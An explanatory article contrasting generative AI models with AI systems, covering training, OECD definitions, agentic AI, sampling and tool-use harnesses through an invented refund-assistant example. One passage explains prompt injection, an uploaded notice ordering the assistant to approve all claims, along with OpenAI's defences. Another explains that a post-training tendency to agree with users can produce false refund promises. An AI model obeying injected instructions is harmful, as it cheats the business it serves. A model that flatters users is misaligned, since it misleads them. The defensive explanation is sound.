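# Generative AI models and AI systems: what separates them and why it matters

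## What are a generative AI model and an AI system?

A generative AI model is a trained neural network that computes new text, images or other content from an input. An AI system consists of one or more models and the parts built around them so that people can use them. These parts include the page or app where a user types, the instructions sent with every request, the links to other software, and any checks on inputs or outputs. In everyday speech, people use the two terms interchangeably. This is mostly harmless because people always use a model through some kind of system.

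ChatGPT and the GPT models are the most familiar example of a system and its models. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the company OpenAI offers through a website and an app. The GPT series of language models (models that work on text, and now often on images and sound as well) computes the chatbot's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses this pair to explain the difference. It describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, since ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other applications.

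A person who uses ChatGPT opens the app, types a question, perhaps attaches a file, and reads the reply. They don't interact with the model directly. The model runs on computers in a data centre, and OpenAI's software puts together the text that goes into it and sends the output back to the screen.

The model and the product can change separately. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and in August 2026 the company gave people on the free plan GPT-5.6 Luna and Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, all in the same app. A model's name may not identify it exactly, since OpenAI tuned that version of Sol for everyday chat and left another version in Work and Codex, its products for professional tasks and programming. Some users can pick a model from a menu, though the choice depends on their plan and workspace settings,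 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. It is just as common for several products to use one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, customers can use the model of that name in ChatGPT Work, in Codex, and through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

Users notice when the model behind a product changes. On 24 November 2026, the news agency Europa Press reported in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) that OpenAI had released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for the Chat tab of ChatGPT. The same day, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that the company was retiring the older model and that the older model's fans thought the replacement inferior. ChatGPT itself remained available. Such complaints are weak evidence about the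 models, because a company can change its instructions or settings in the same week as the model, and users have no good way to tell which change they are noticing.

### Inside the model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's models as large sets of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights, together with code that uses those numbers. The numbers belong to a neural network, which is made of small, connected calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on after a simple adjustment. A large weight gives one unit a strong effect on another. The plan of the layers and their connections is called the network's architecture. Engineers choose the architecture, but the weights are set by training.

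A network can only do arithmetic, so software first has to convert text into numbers. The software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each distinct token has its own number.

A language model's training begins with predicting the next token. OpenAI gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the network's predictions are largely random. The training procedure compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After millions of sentences, the network gives "right" a high probability and also gives some probability to "around" and "back". OpenAI writes that the model keeps no copies of the sentences and that only its parameters change. A model may still repeat some of its training data, and the company removes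 duplicates to make this less likely.

This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, who put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet much of an assistant. In a second stage, post-training, developers train the network further on examples they have chosen. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, as judged by people or by an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Post-training changes the same parameters that pre-training set. The parameters then normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so one customer's conversation does not by itself change the parameters used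 to answer another customer.

Calling a generative AI model a "model" is a little odd, since a model is usually a model *of* something. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers, regulators and standards bodies use both terms, explains the name historically. In older AI programs, the model was the part that represented the outside world, for instance by predicting that food will spoil in a closed fridge, while another part chose what to do. Language models now carry out the task themselves. They inherited the name because neural networks began as models of the neurons in a brain, and because the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models today, came out of a field that already called its work language modelling. The paper describes GPT-3, an early model in the GPT series, as a model of the text it had learned from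 once pre-training was complete, but suggests that after post-training it was at best an imprecise model of a perfect assistant.

A generative AI model produces new content, such as a paragraph or a picture, that follows patterns in the data it learned from. Many other AI models only sort or score. A spam filter labels an email, for example, and a fraud detector assigns a number to a payment. The two kinds of model are more alike internally than their outputs suggest. At each step, a text model also scores the possible next tokens, and repeating that step hundreds or thousands of times produces an essay. Image models mainly learn how pixels relate to one another and to the captions that accompany pictures.

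### From prompt to reply

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for help planning a trip. The model's parameters reflect what its training data contained about geography, transport and food, and the output is an itinerary. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition many laws borrow, uses "inference" more broadly to also include deriving the model from data.

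The output grows one token at a time. The whole input passes through the network, which computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The longer text then goes through the network again, and this repeats until the software selects a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers even when nobody has changed anything. Many recent models generate intermediate working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before the answer. This uses more computing power and tends to help with hard problems. In August 2026, OpenAI added a slider that lets ChatGPT subscribers control how much of this thinking goes into a reply.

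The input to a model is called the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt usually includes the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message, and it begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever built the system. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes how this works for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps starts with a system prompt that supplies up-to-date information, such as details of Anthropic's current products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises these instructions from time to time. The revisions do not apply to the API, so a developer who uses the same Claude model through the API writes their own instructions and may get noticeably different replies to the same question.

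For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of its core system prompt, which it uses in some of the chats where web search is off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish, so users often cannot find out exactly what text the model received before their question.

### The refund assistant

Many AI systems involve more than one company. Bengio and colleagues mention a firm that designs a customer service chatbot and powers it with another company's AI. The rest of this discussion uses an invented example with three companies. A laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it through an API. A software firm uses that access to build a refund assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about cancelled bookings and can pay money back. A travel company buys the assistant and puts it on its website under its own brand.

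The model's parameters never leave the laboratory's computers. The software firm sends and receives text, and pays by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the price of Claude Fable 5.2 at its launch on 9 November 2026 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the laboratory charged the same, an exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens would cost the firm 2.8 cents.

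Control over the assistant divides roughly as follows.

- The laboratory controls the architecture, the training data and the parameters, including everything that post-training did to the model's habits of refusing, agreeing or apologising. It can run checks of its own on the requests that arrive. It also decides which versions of the model are for sale, and when to withdraw one.
- The software firm controls the choice of model, the system prompt, and the code that assembles each input. It decides which documents and records the assistant can draw on, which actions it can set off (looking up a booking, say, or issuing a payment), and what checks a reply must pass before a customer reads it.
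- The travel company controls its refund policy and the copy of it that the assistant works from, the connection to its booking records, and whatever settings the software firm has left open, such as the largest sum the assistant may pay out without a member of staff. It decides where the assistant appears, what customers learn about it, and whether to switch it off.

The customer controls the words they type and nothing else.

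Real arrangements are often more complicated. Some laboratories publish their parameters for anyone to download, in which case the software firm could hold its own copy and train it further. Some sell further training as a service, so that two companies shape the same parameters. A single company may also play two of the three parts, or all of them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But even the simple version causes trouble, because each company can see and change only part of the whole. The laboratory has probably never read the travel company's refund policy. The travel company may not know which model it is paying for, and if the laboratory retires that model and the software firm moves to another, the chat window will look the same.

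Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she will get a full refund on a ticket that the travel company sells as non-refundable. This error could have several causes, and the customer would see the same answer in each case. Post-training may have made the model tend to agree with users. The software firm's system prompt may have told the assistant to be generous but left out the exceptions. The travel company may have uploaded last year's policy. Or the error may have come from how the parts were combined, even though each was acceptable on its own.

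Who could have prevented the error is a separate question, because the company whose part went wrong need not be the one best placed to catch the mistake. Checking every promised refund against the booking record might stop the error whatever its origin, and so might requiring a member of staff to approve large sums. Both questions get harder when people disagree about where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. Sun and colleagues point out that new laws, including the European Union's AI Act, give different duties to those who supply models and those who supply or use systems, but that it is often unclear whether a modification changed the model or something around it.

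## How does the OECD definition separate the model from the system?

The OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the most widely copied. It is part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the OECD Council adopted in May 2019. The Council rewrote the definition on 8 November 2023.

The OECD definition separates AI systems from other software and does not use the word "model". Other OECD documents explain how a system relates to the models inside it, but they have used "model" in different senses over the years.

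The OECD chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" itself because, as *What is AI?* explains, a system is more tangible and gives policymakers more to work with. The OECD also concedes that there is no clear line between AI and everything else, only a range of features that people associate with AI. One of its examples is optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text. Most people once considered it AI but no longer do, although it uses textbook AI methods.

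### The definition, phrase by phrase

The OECD definition broadly describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Under the definition, systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use.

Almost any software meets the "machine-based" requirement. A panel of loan officers does not, even if it follows fixed rules, so it is not an AI system. The "explicit or implicit objectives" are the goals the system works towards, whether a developer has written them down or the rules and training data imply them.

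The phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" narrows the definition most. Models come in here only through the OECD's explanation of "infers". In a post on the 2023 changes, the OECD says that a system infers when it takes input from its environment and computes an output by passing that input through one or more models and their underlying algorithms. Its example is a program that recognises objects in pictures by passing the pixels through a neural network, which produces a label for the object.

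During development, input includes training data and the knowledge, rules and code that people provide. In use, it may be a prompt or a search query. For the refund assistant, it would be the customer's question, the booking record and the refund policy. The OECD definition also covers AI systems that don't use machine learning, in which people write down knowledge as explicit rules and the program reasons from them.

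The outputs may be "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and they must be able to influence an environment. A system whose outputs nobody has acted on yet still qualifies, because the definition only requires that they "can" have an influence. The refund assistant influences a virtual environment when it changes a booking record, and if it pays money back, the effects soon reach beyond the computer.

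Autonomy, in the OECD's usage, is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people delegate a task to it. Adaptiveness mostly concerns machine-learning systems that keep changing their models after deployment, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice or a music service that follows a listener's taste. The definition allows for different levels of both properties and sets no minimum for either, so a system that never adapts can still be an AI system.

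The OECD calls adaptation after deployment highly significant for regulation because it may invalidate assurances about safety and performance that held at release. A regulator would then need assurances covering every future version of the system, under every sequence of data it might receive, which are much harder to provide than assurances for a system that stays the same. Automated tests during adaptation could help to some extent, for instance by catching bias that develops after an inspector has certified the system as fair.

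This account of adaptiveness does not fit the refund assistant well. If the laboratory keeps the model's parameters fixed, the assistant rates low on adaptiveness. But the travel company could rewrite its refund policy every week, which would change the assistant's replies and make an inspector's assurance from last month as out of date as if the parameters had changed.

### What changed in 2023

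The shorter 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had defined. The table lists the main changes and the OECD's reasons for them.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some objectives lie in rules or arise in training, and no developer states them directly |
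| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives" | Input from people or machines plays an important part |
| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, with "content" added | To make clear that generative AI falls under the Recommendation |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too, since they accept real actions |
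| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing, and the old wording could suggest a single system whose level of autonomy shifts |

The OECD regards text, video and images as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions, so on that view the 2019 text covered chatbots even before "content" was added. This makes some sense for a language model, since it predicts tokens. But few people who read "predictions" in a legal document would think of an essay or a picture, and adding "content" makes clear that both are included.

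The OECD had already listed generative models before 2023, in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022), a tool that helps policymakers compare systems. Its examples included naive Bayes and hidden Markov models, which are older statistical methods, and generative adversarial networks, which people used mainly to make images. The framework came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT.

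The phrase "human-defined objectives" had drawn criticism. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a guide to where AI definitions come from, objects that people may not always define the objectives of AI agents. The OECD dropped the phrase but still holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started the development process. It also accepts that some systems develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

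### The model as a core component

In its explanatory memorandum on the new definition, published on 5 March 2024, the OECD (2024) calls a model a "core component" of an AI system, the one that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Developers typically build a system from one or more models, which they may write by hand or produce by machine learning.

The memorandum divides a system's life into a build phase and a use phase. In the build phase, developers use training data, rules or code to produce a model. In the use phase, the finished system receives input from its environment, runs it through the model and produces an output that may affect the environment. The model is therefore the product of the build phase and a component of the system in the use phase. Sun and colleagues also quote the memorandum's remark that a model's parameters change while developers build it but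 "usually remain fixed after deployment".

The OECD warns that its two-phase picture shows only one possible arrangement. Those who deploy a system may fine-tune its model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or keep training it during operation, and either can greatly change how the system behaves. If the software firm fine-tuned the laboratory's model on old refund conversations, it would be building the model as well as using it.

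The Recommendation's list of the stages in a system's life includes one at which developers build models "and/or adapt existing model(s) to specific tasks". In the 2022 framework, the same stage was "building and using the model". The current wording suits a market in which most firms start from a model that somebody else has trained.

Elsewhere in the Recommendation, the OECD lists models as "AI knowledge", along with data, code, algorithms and know-how. People need these resources to take part in building or running a system. On this reading, a laboratory that sells access to its model would be supplying one of these resources to the software firm.

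The OECD treats the model as the part of an AI system that computes, while the whole system has objectives, takes in input and influences an environment. This distinction is easy to apply to the refund assistant that the customer uses, but harder to apply to the laboratory's own service, which runs the model on the laboratory's computers and answers requests through an API. That service is machine-based, infers from input and generates content that can influence an environment, so it seems to meet the definition of an AI system before the software firm has written any code. If so, a model needs very little around it to become a system, and the definition does not specify the minimum.

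### How "model" changed its meaning

Part of the difficulty is historical. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD's vocabulary goes back to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (they cite the third edition, from 2009). The book describes an AI program as an agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors.

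Russell and Norvig separate the agent function from the agent program. The function is a mathematical description of which action follows from everything the agent has perceived so far. The program is the software that carries this out on some physical machine. In their formula,

agent = architecture + program

where the architecture consists of the sensors, the actuators and the computing device. A model, in this scheme, is an optional extra that represents the outside world and leaves the choice of action to the rest of the program.

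Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, illustrates the division. As the OECD describes it, human engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, which were enough for it to play legal moves, but its good moves came largely from reasoning through possible continuations of the game. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the rules were a model of chess, and Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through continuations.

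In 2018 the OECD assembled more than 50 experts to prepare its AI principles. It published their work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), which kept the textbook's design but renamed some of its parts. As the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* summarises it, a system has sensors that collect data, "operational logic" that interprets the data for a given set of objectives, and actuators that change the environment. The expert group described a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of that environment, and treated getting an outcome from the model as a separate process called model interpretation.

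Sun and colleagues object that the scheme allows people to be the sensors and actuators, so a program that calculates credit scores is not a complete AI system until it has, for example, a bank employee to approve or refuse the loan. They also object that it mixes physical objects with abstract ones. A self-driving car would consist of a radar, an engine and a logical mapping between them, without the computer that runs the mapping. Russell and Norvig had avoided this by separating the function from the program and including the computing device.

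Sun and colleagues' objection to the phrase "actionable representation" is weaker. They note that the OECD never defined it, and that a 2018 machine learning paper gives it a narrow technical meaning that would not fit all AI systems. But the OECD was writing for policymakers and most likely meant a representation that can inform actions, which is also what Sun and colleagues suppose.

The larger change came with the 2022 framework, which sorts the features of an AI system under five headings, one of which is "AI Model". To simplify its diagram, the OECD combined the boxes for "perceiving" and "data/input", and those for "outcomes" and "acting". Sun and colleagues observe that the label "AI model" also replaced "operational logic". The diagram therefore showed the model turning inputs into outputs, although the text still described it as an actionable representation of the environment.

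The merger also left no obvious place for the software that collects and cleans data before a model receives it, because the diagram shows inputs going straight from the environment to the model. Sun and colleagues also object to a sentence in which models "interact with" environments. They argue that a game-playing model produces a probability for each possible move, and the rest of the system makes the move.

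By 2024 the newer sense had won, though the older one survived beside it. Sun and colleagues list five descriptions of a model in the memorandum:

- a core component of a system
- a representation of some entity, process or data, in wording taken from an international standard
- an input-output function, such as a decision tree or a neural network
- a picture of how the environment changes, which lets a system compare the consequences of its actions
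- the policy or Q-function that a program acquires through model-free reinforcement learning

The last item comes from model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without building a model of how its environment works. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, or a Q-function, which estimates how good each action would be in a given situation. The OECD counts either of these as an AI model "in the more general sense of an input-output function", despite the method's name.

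The table shows how the word moved. It simplifies a longer comparison by Sun and colleagues.

| Text | Name for the part that represents the environment | Name for what turns inputs into outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 2009 | Model (in some agents only) | Agent function, or agent program for the actual software |
| OECD, 2019 | Model | Operational logic |
| OECD, 2022 | AI model (in the text) | AI model (in the diagram) |
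| OECD, 2024 | AI model (in some passages) | AI model |

### Did the OECD blur the boundary?

Sun and colleagues argue that each OECD revision broadened the meaning of "model" without making the change clear, until the word could refer to a part of the system, an abstract summary of the whole system, or the logic that drives it.

This criticism is part of a wider review of definitions. Its researchers searched three databases of academic work published since 2012 for papers in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers about particular fields such as medicine, they screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also searched by hand through more than 80 regulations, standards and policy documents up to October 2025, focusing on the European Union, the United States and China. A native speaker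 of Mandarin assessed and translated the Chinese texts.

Together the searches produced 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. These totals are rough, since a definition found in both searches counts twice, but a gap of nearly two to one is too large to dismiss. The figure of 896 papers at the start of the paper's summary reflects how widely it searched more than how much it found. The paper plausibly attributes the gap to policymakers, who were mainly interested in systems and urgently needed a separate definition of a model only when laws began to give model makers their own duties. Many of the model definitions it found define a model by reference to the system, or cover only one kind of model.

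The review also traces how the definitions influenced one another. The international standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, refers to the 2019 expert paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology states that it adapted its 2023 definition from the OECD and from that standard. The EU's AI Act adopted most of the OECD's 2023 wording. The evidence of borrowing is good for the US definition, which names its sources. For the EU definition, the evidence consists of recitals, supporting documents and closely similar wording. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its definition with the draft AI Act in mind.

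The charge seems fair as a description of the OECD's documents, since the 2022 text and diagram do not match and the 2024 memorandum uses one word for several things. But if the OECD had kept the 2019 meaning of the term, it would have struggled to call GPT-5 a model, because language models carry out tasks themselves. Even Sun and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in technology, not to anyone's decision to redefine the term. The better criticism is that the OECD adopted the new meaning without dropping the old one.

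The 2022 framework's examples also separate the model from the rest of the system more clearly than its diagram does. The framework observes that the vast majority of AI systems in real use combine several models with other software, and gives Google Photos as an example. When someone searches their pictures by date, ordinary software designed by people looks up the date stored with each photo. When they search for "flowers", an AI model recognises which photos match.

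The OECD's main defence is that its Recommendation is a political commitment, not binding law. The OECD acknowledges in its memorandum that "different interpretations" of the word "model" exist and chooses one for its own purposes. It also states that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", which rests with humans and which each jurisdiction may regulate as it likes. Sun and colleagues accept loose terms in a non-binding text, but they worry about what happens when lawmakers import those terms into rules that assign legal obligations.

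The OECD wanted lawmakers to borrow its wording, which weakens this defence. It gave alignment with regulation in the European Union and Japan as one reason for the timing of its 2023 revision, so it can hardly disclaim responsibility for how the law uses its definition. But it did warn that lawmakers might need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context. The sentence they borrowed also does not mention models, so a legislature that wants to separate model makers from system makers has to write that rule itself. Most of the confusion that Sun and colleagues document is in the explanatory texts, where it can still do harm because officials and courts may consult such texts when the law is unclear.

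The OECD also divides responsibility in a way that depends less on where the model ends. Under the Recommendation, everyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle should be accountable according to their role, the context and, for managing risk, their ability to act. They should also cooperate with their suppliers and keep records that make data and decisions traceable. For the refund assistant, this means asking what each of the three companies did and could have done.

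The 2022 framework covers the risks of the model itself in more detail and distinguishes three arrangements. If a developer offers the same trained model to everyone, the developer is generally best placed to manage most of those risks. If customers can retrain or customise the model, many of the duties would probably shift to whoever does so. If a developer trains a model for one customer on that customer's data, the developer keeps most of the duties.

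These are sensible starting points, but applying them still requires separating the model from the system. The software firm wrote a system prompt that told the assistant to be generous. Whether this counts as customising the model, and so moves duties to the firm, depends on whether the prompt is part of the model. The framework gives retraining on different data as an example of customisation and does not discuss prompts.

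### Agents under the same definition

The definition has since had to cover systems that do more than answer questions. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper published on 13 February 2026, compares other sources' definitions of AI agents and agentic AI with the elements of the 2023 definition.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. An AI agent is a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach particular goals. Agentic AI generally means several such agents working together. They divide a task, hand parts of it to one another and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little human supervision. Both are kinds of AI system, so the OECD could leave its 2023 definition of an AI system unchanged.

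PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in a trade publication on online advertising, reports that all 18 sources in the comparison cited objectives and outputs, and that the outputs were usually actions. Autonomy was also prevalent. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference were common, though inference was often only implied. Only four sources cited data or input. Writers on agents thus mostly stress what the whole system is for and what it does, and give less attention to how a model takes in data and computes from it.

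A system's autonomy can change while its model and the model's parameters stay the same. The paper describes four levels of autonomy, according to PPC Land. At the lowest, the refund assistant could only recommend a refund, and a member of staff would decide. At the second, it would prepare the payment and wait for approval. At the third, it would pay unless somebody stepped in, and at the highest, it would pay with no human involvement. The software firm and the travel company would choose among these levels by changing what the surrounding software permits.

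The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, a term it reserves for systems that can form goals independently, reason over long stretches and change strategy. A thermostat acts without anyone's help, but it cannot reason about goals.

Inference has also changed. In the 2024 memorandum, it generally meant the step from an input to an output. For agentic AI, the 2026 paper describes a longer process in which systems work through chains of thought, reflect on their own results and have several agents criticise one another's work before producing an output. A single output may therefore depend on many runs of several models. The definition still fits fairly well because "infers" has always referred to the system, not the model.

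The OECD definition is less useful for counting systems. If the refund assistant passes a request to an airline's agent, which consults a third agent at a bank, the three might be one AI system or three, and the definition contains no rule for deciding. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven laws and policy frameworks including the OECD Recommendation, argues more broadly that such frameworks repeatedly fail to reach the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. The OECD definition is open to this objection because it covers an agent however engineers have built it. That generality has kept the definition usable through several changes in technology, but it also gives a regulator nothing specific to inspect. PPC Land reports that the OECD's own paper lists the different architectures behind agentic AI among the subjects that need further work.

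## What has to be added to a model before it can serve a user?

The OECD definition does not specify how much additional software a model needs before it can serve a user. One run of a language model produces a list of numbers, one for every token in its vocabulary. A customer who wants a refund can't use that list, so other software has to turn the numbers into words and connect the words to bookings, payments and a screen.

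### From scores to words

Engineers call these numbers logits, or simply scores. The higher a token's score, the likelier it is to come next, given all the tokens so far. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that the system's operator can choose.

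Suppose the refund assistant's reply so far reads "You will receive a" and only three tokens could follow: "refund" with a score of 2, "voucher" with 1 and "credit" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so "refund" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores.

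| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "voucher" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "credit" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The parameters and scores are the same at every temperature, but about 33 in 100 customers would read something other than "refund" at temperature 1, compared with about 13 in 100 at temperature 0.5.

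The software then needs a rule for picking a token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest one, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature towards zero has the same effect. Greedy decoding makes replies more repeatable but doesn't make them true. If the network wrongly gave "voucher" the highest score, every customer would see that error.

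Another common rule, top-p sampling, discards the unlikely tokens before it picks at random. It adds tokens to the pool, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total at least p. With p set to 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "refund" and "voucher" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "credit" and rescales the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27.

Choosing a token happens outside the network. In sample code from Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, the model returns its scores, and the program then divides them by the temperature, applies softmax and draws a token.

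The software repeats these steps for every token, so a small chance of picking a less probable token at each step becomes a large chance over a long reply. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, a 300-token reply would include at least one less probable token about 95% of the time.

### The path of one message

Suppose a customer tells the refund assistant that she cancelled her flight to Lisbon last night and wants her money back. Her message goes through roughly these steps, some more than once.

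| Step | Takes in | Produces | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and tokenising | Typed text and attached files | Token numbers | The network has nothing to calculate with |
| Assembling the context | System prompt, earlier messages, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, the new message | One long sequence | The reply covers refunds in general and ignores this company and customer |
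| Running the model | That sequence | A score for each possible next token | There is no reply |
| Sampling and looping | Scores | A complete text | There are scores but no words |
| Parsing and executing tool calls | A request in the model's output | A booking record, a payment or an error message | The reply promises a refund that nobody pays |
| Filtering | Inputs, requests or draft replies | The same text, a changed text or a block | Mistakes and abuse pass through unchecked |
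| Display | The finished text | Words, links and buttons on a screen | The customer gets raw code or nothing |
| Logging | Data from all the other steps | A record | Nobody can trace an error |
| Stored memory | Facts from this conversation | Notes for later ones | The customer has to explain everything again next week |

Systems differ in when they tokenise the context. A firm that uses a model through an API usually assembles the context as ordinary text, and the laboratory's computers tokenise all of it when the request arrives.

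### Building the input

To clean the user's input, the software firm's code might strip the formatting from a pasted email, extract the text from a PDF or delete a card number. Errors in this step are easy to miss. If the code drops the second page of a PDF, the model will still write a fluent reply based on the first page alone.

Suzuki and Wang, in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*, describe tokenising as the step that converts raw text into sequences a network can handle, and converts them back into text. Byte pair encoding, a common method, starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. It is a compromise between keeping sequences short and coping with words that never appeared in the training data. The software must use the same token list the developer used to train the model, because with any other list the token numbers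 would stand for different pieces of text.

The system also has to add markers that separate one message from another. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a series of models whose parameters anyone can download, on a message format named harmony, and warns that the models "will not work correctly" without it. Firms that reach the models through an API can ignore this, because the provider's software applies the format.

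Assembling the context takes more judgement. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to resend the earlier conversation with each request. It also sends descriptions of the tools that the model's output may request. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, count towards the maximum input length and are billed as input tokens. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, since models tend to choose more accurately when there are fewer.

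Retrieval gives the model documents that were not in its training data. In one common design, the software firm cuts the travel company's refund policy into short passages in advance. A separate model, an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the software fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Even when the policy is up to date, the software might fetch a passage that grants refunds on cancelled flights but miss the next one, which excludes the cheapest fares.

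Losing part of the history can make a good model look bad. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in Claude Code, the company's programming product. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued to edit files and request tools, but without the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

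This account is specific enough to be believable, even though a company has an obvious interest in blaming its product code when customers suspect that it has made the model worse. The company identifies the faulty change, gives dates, and admits that its code reviews and automated tests missed the problem. The bug arose where Claude Code's handling of context interacted with the API and the model's reasoning, so testing any of these alone might not have revealed it.

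Everything in the context reaches the network as one sequence of tokens, including text that nobody meant as an instruction. A customer could upload an "airline notice" with a line ordering the assistant to approve all claims. This is called prompt injection, and any document or tool result added to the context can carry it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that family of models, describes two defences. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions, and to follow system messages over developers' messages and developers' messages over users' messages. It also restricts the surrounding software. Once ChatGPT has used a connector, which links it to a source such as the user's email, its browser opens only stored copies of web pages, so even if the training fails, a live request cannot carry private data to an attacker's site.

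### Why the model cannot pay the refund

Each step of a language model's calculation ends in scores for tokens, so the model can produce text that asks for a payment but cannot make the payment itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division, in which the model returns a structured request and the developer's code carries it out.

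For the customer with the cancelled flight, the exchange between the software firm's code and the model might run as follows.

1. The code sends the context, including descriptions of a tool that looks up bookings and a tool that issues refunds.
2. The model's output is a request to look up a booking. It contains the tool's name and the booking reference, and the API's response includes a label showing that the output stopped for a tool.
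3. The code fetches the booking from the travel company's records.
4. The code sends a new request to the model, containing everything from before plus the booking.
5. The model's output is a request for a refund of €240.
6. The code checks this request, calls the payment service and sends the result to the model, which then outputs a reply for the customer.

Engineers call the software that runs this loop a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The loop ends when the model's output contains no more tool requests, or when something else stops it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

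Resending everything costs money. If the first request has 2,000 tokens and each round adds 200, the three requests in this example total 6,600 input tokens. At the launch price of Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost about 5.3 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for the first request alone. Providers reduce this cost by caching the repeated part of the input, which means keeping it ready for reuse for a while.

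Anthropic notes that Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the description and the results. The model also doesn't need the password to the payment service, which can stay in the software firm's code. The firm can check each request there before any money moves.

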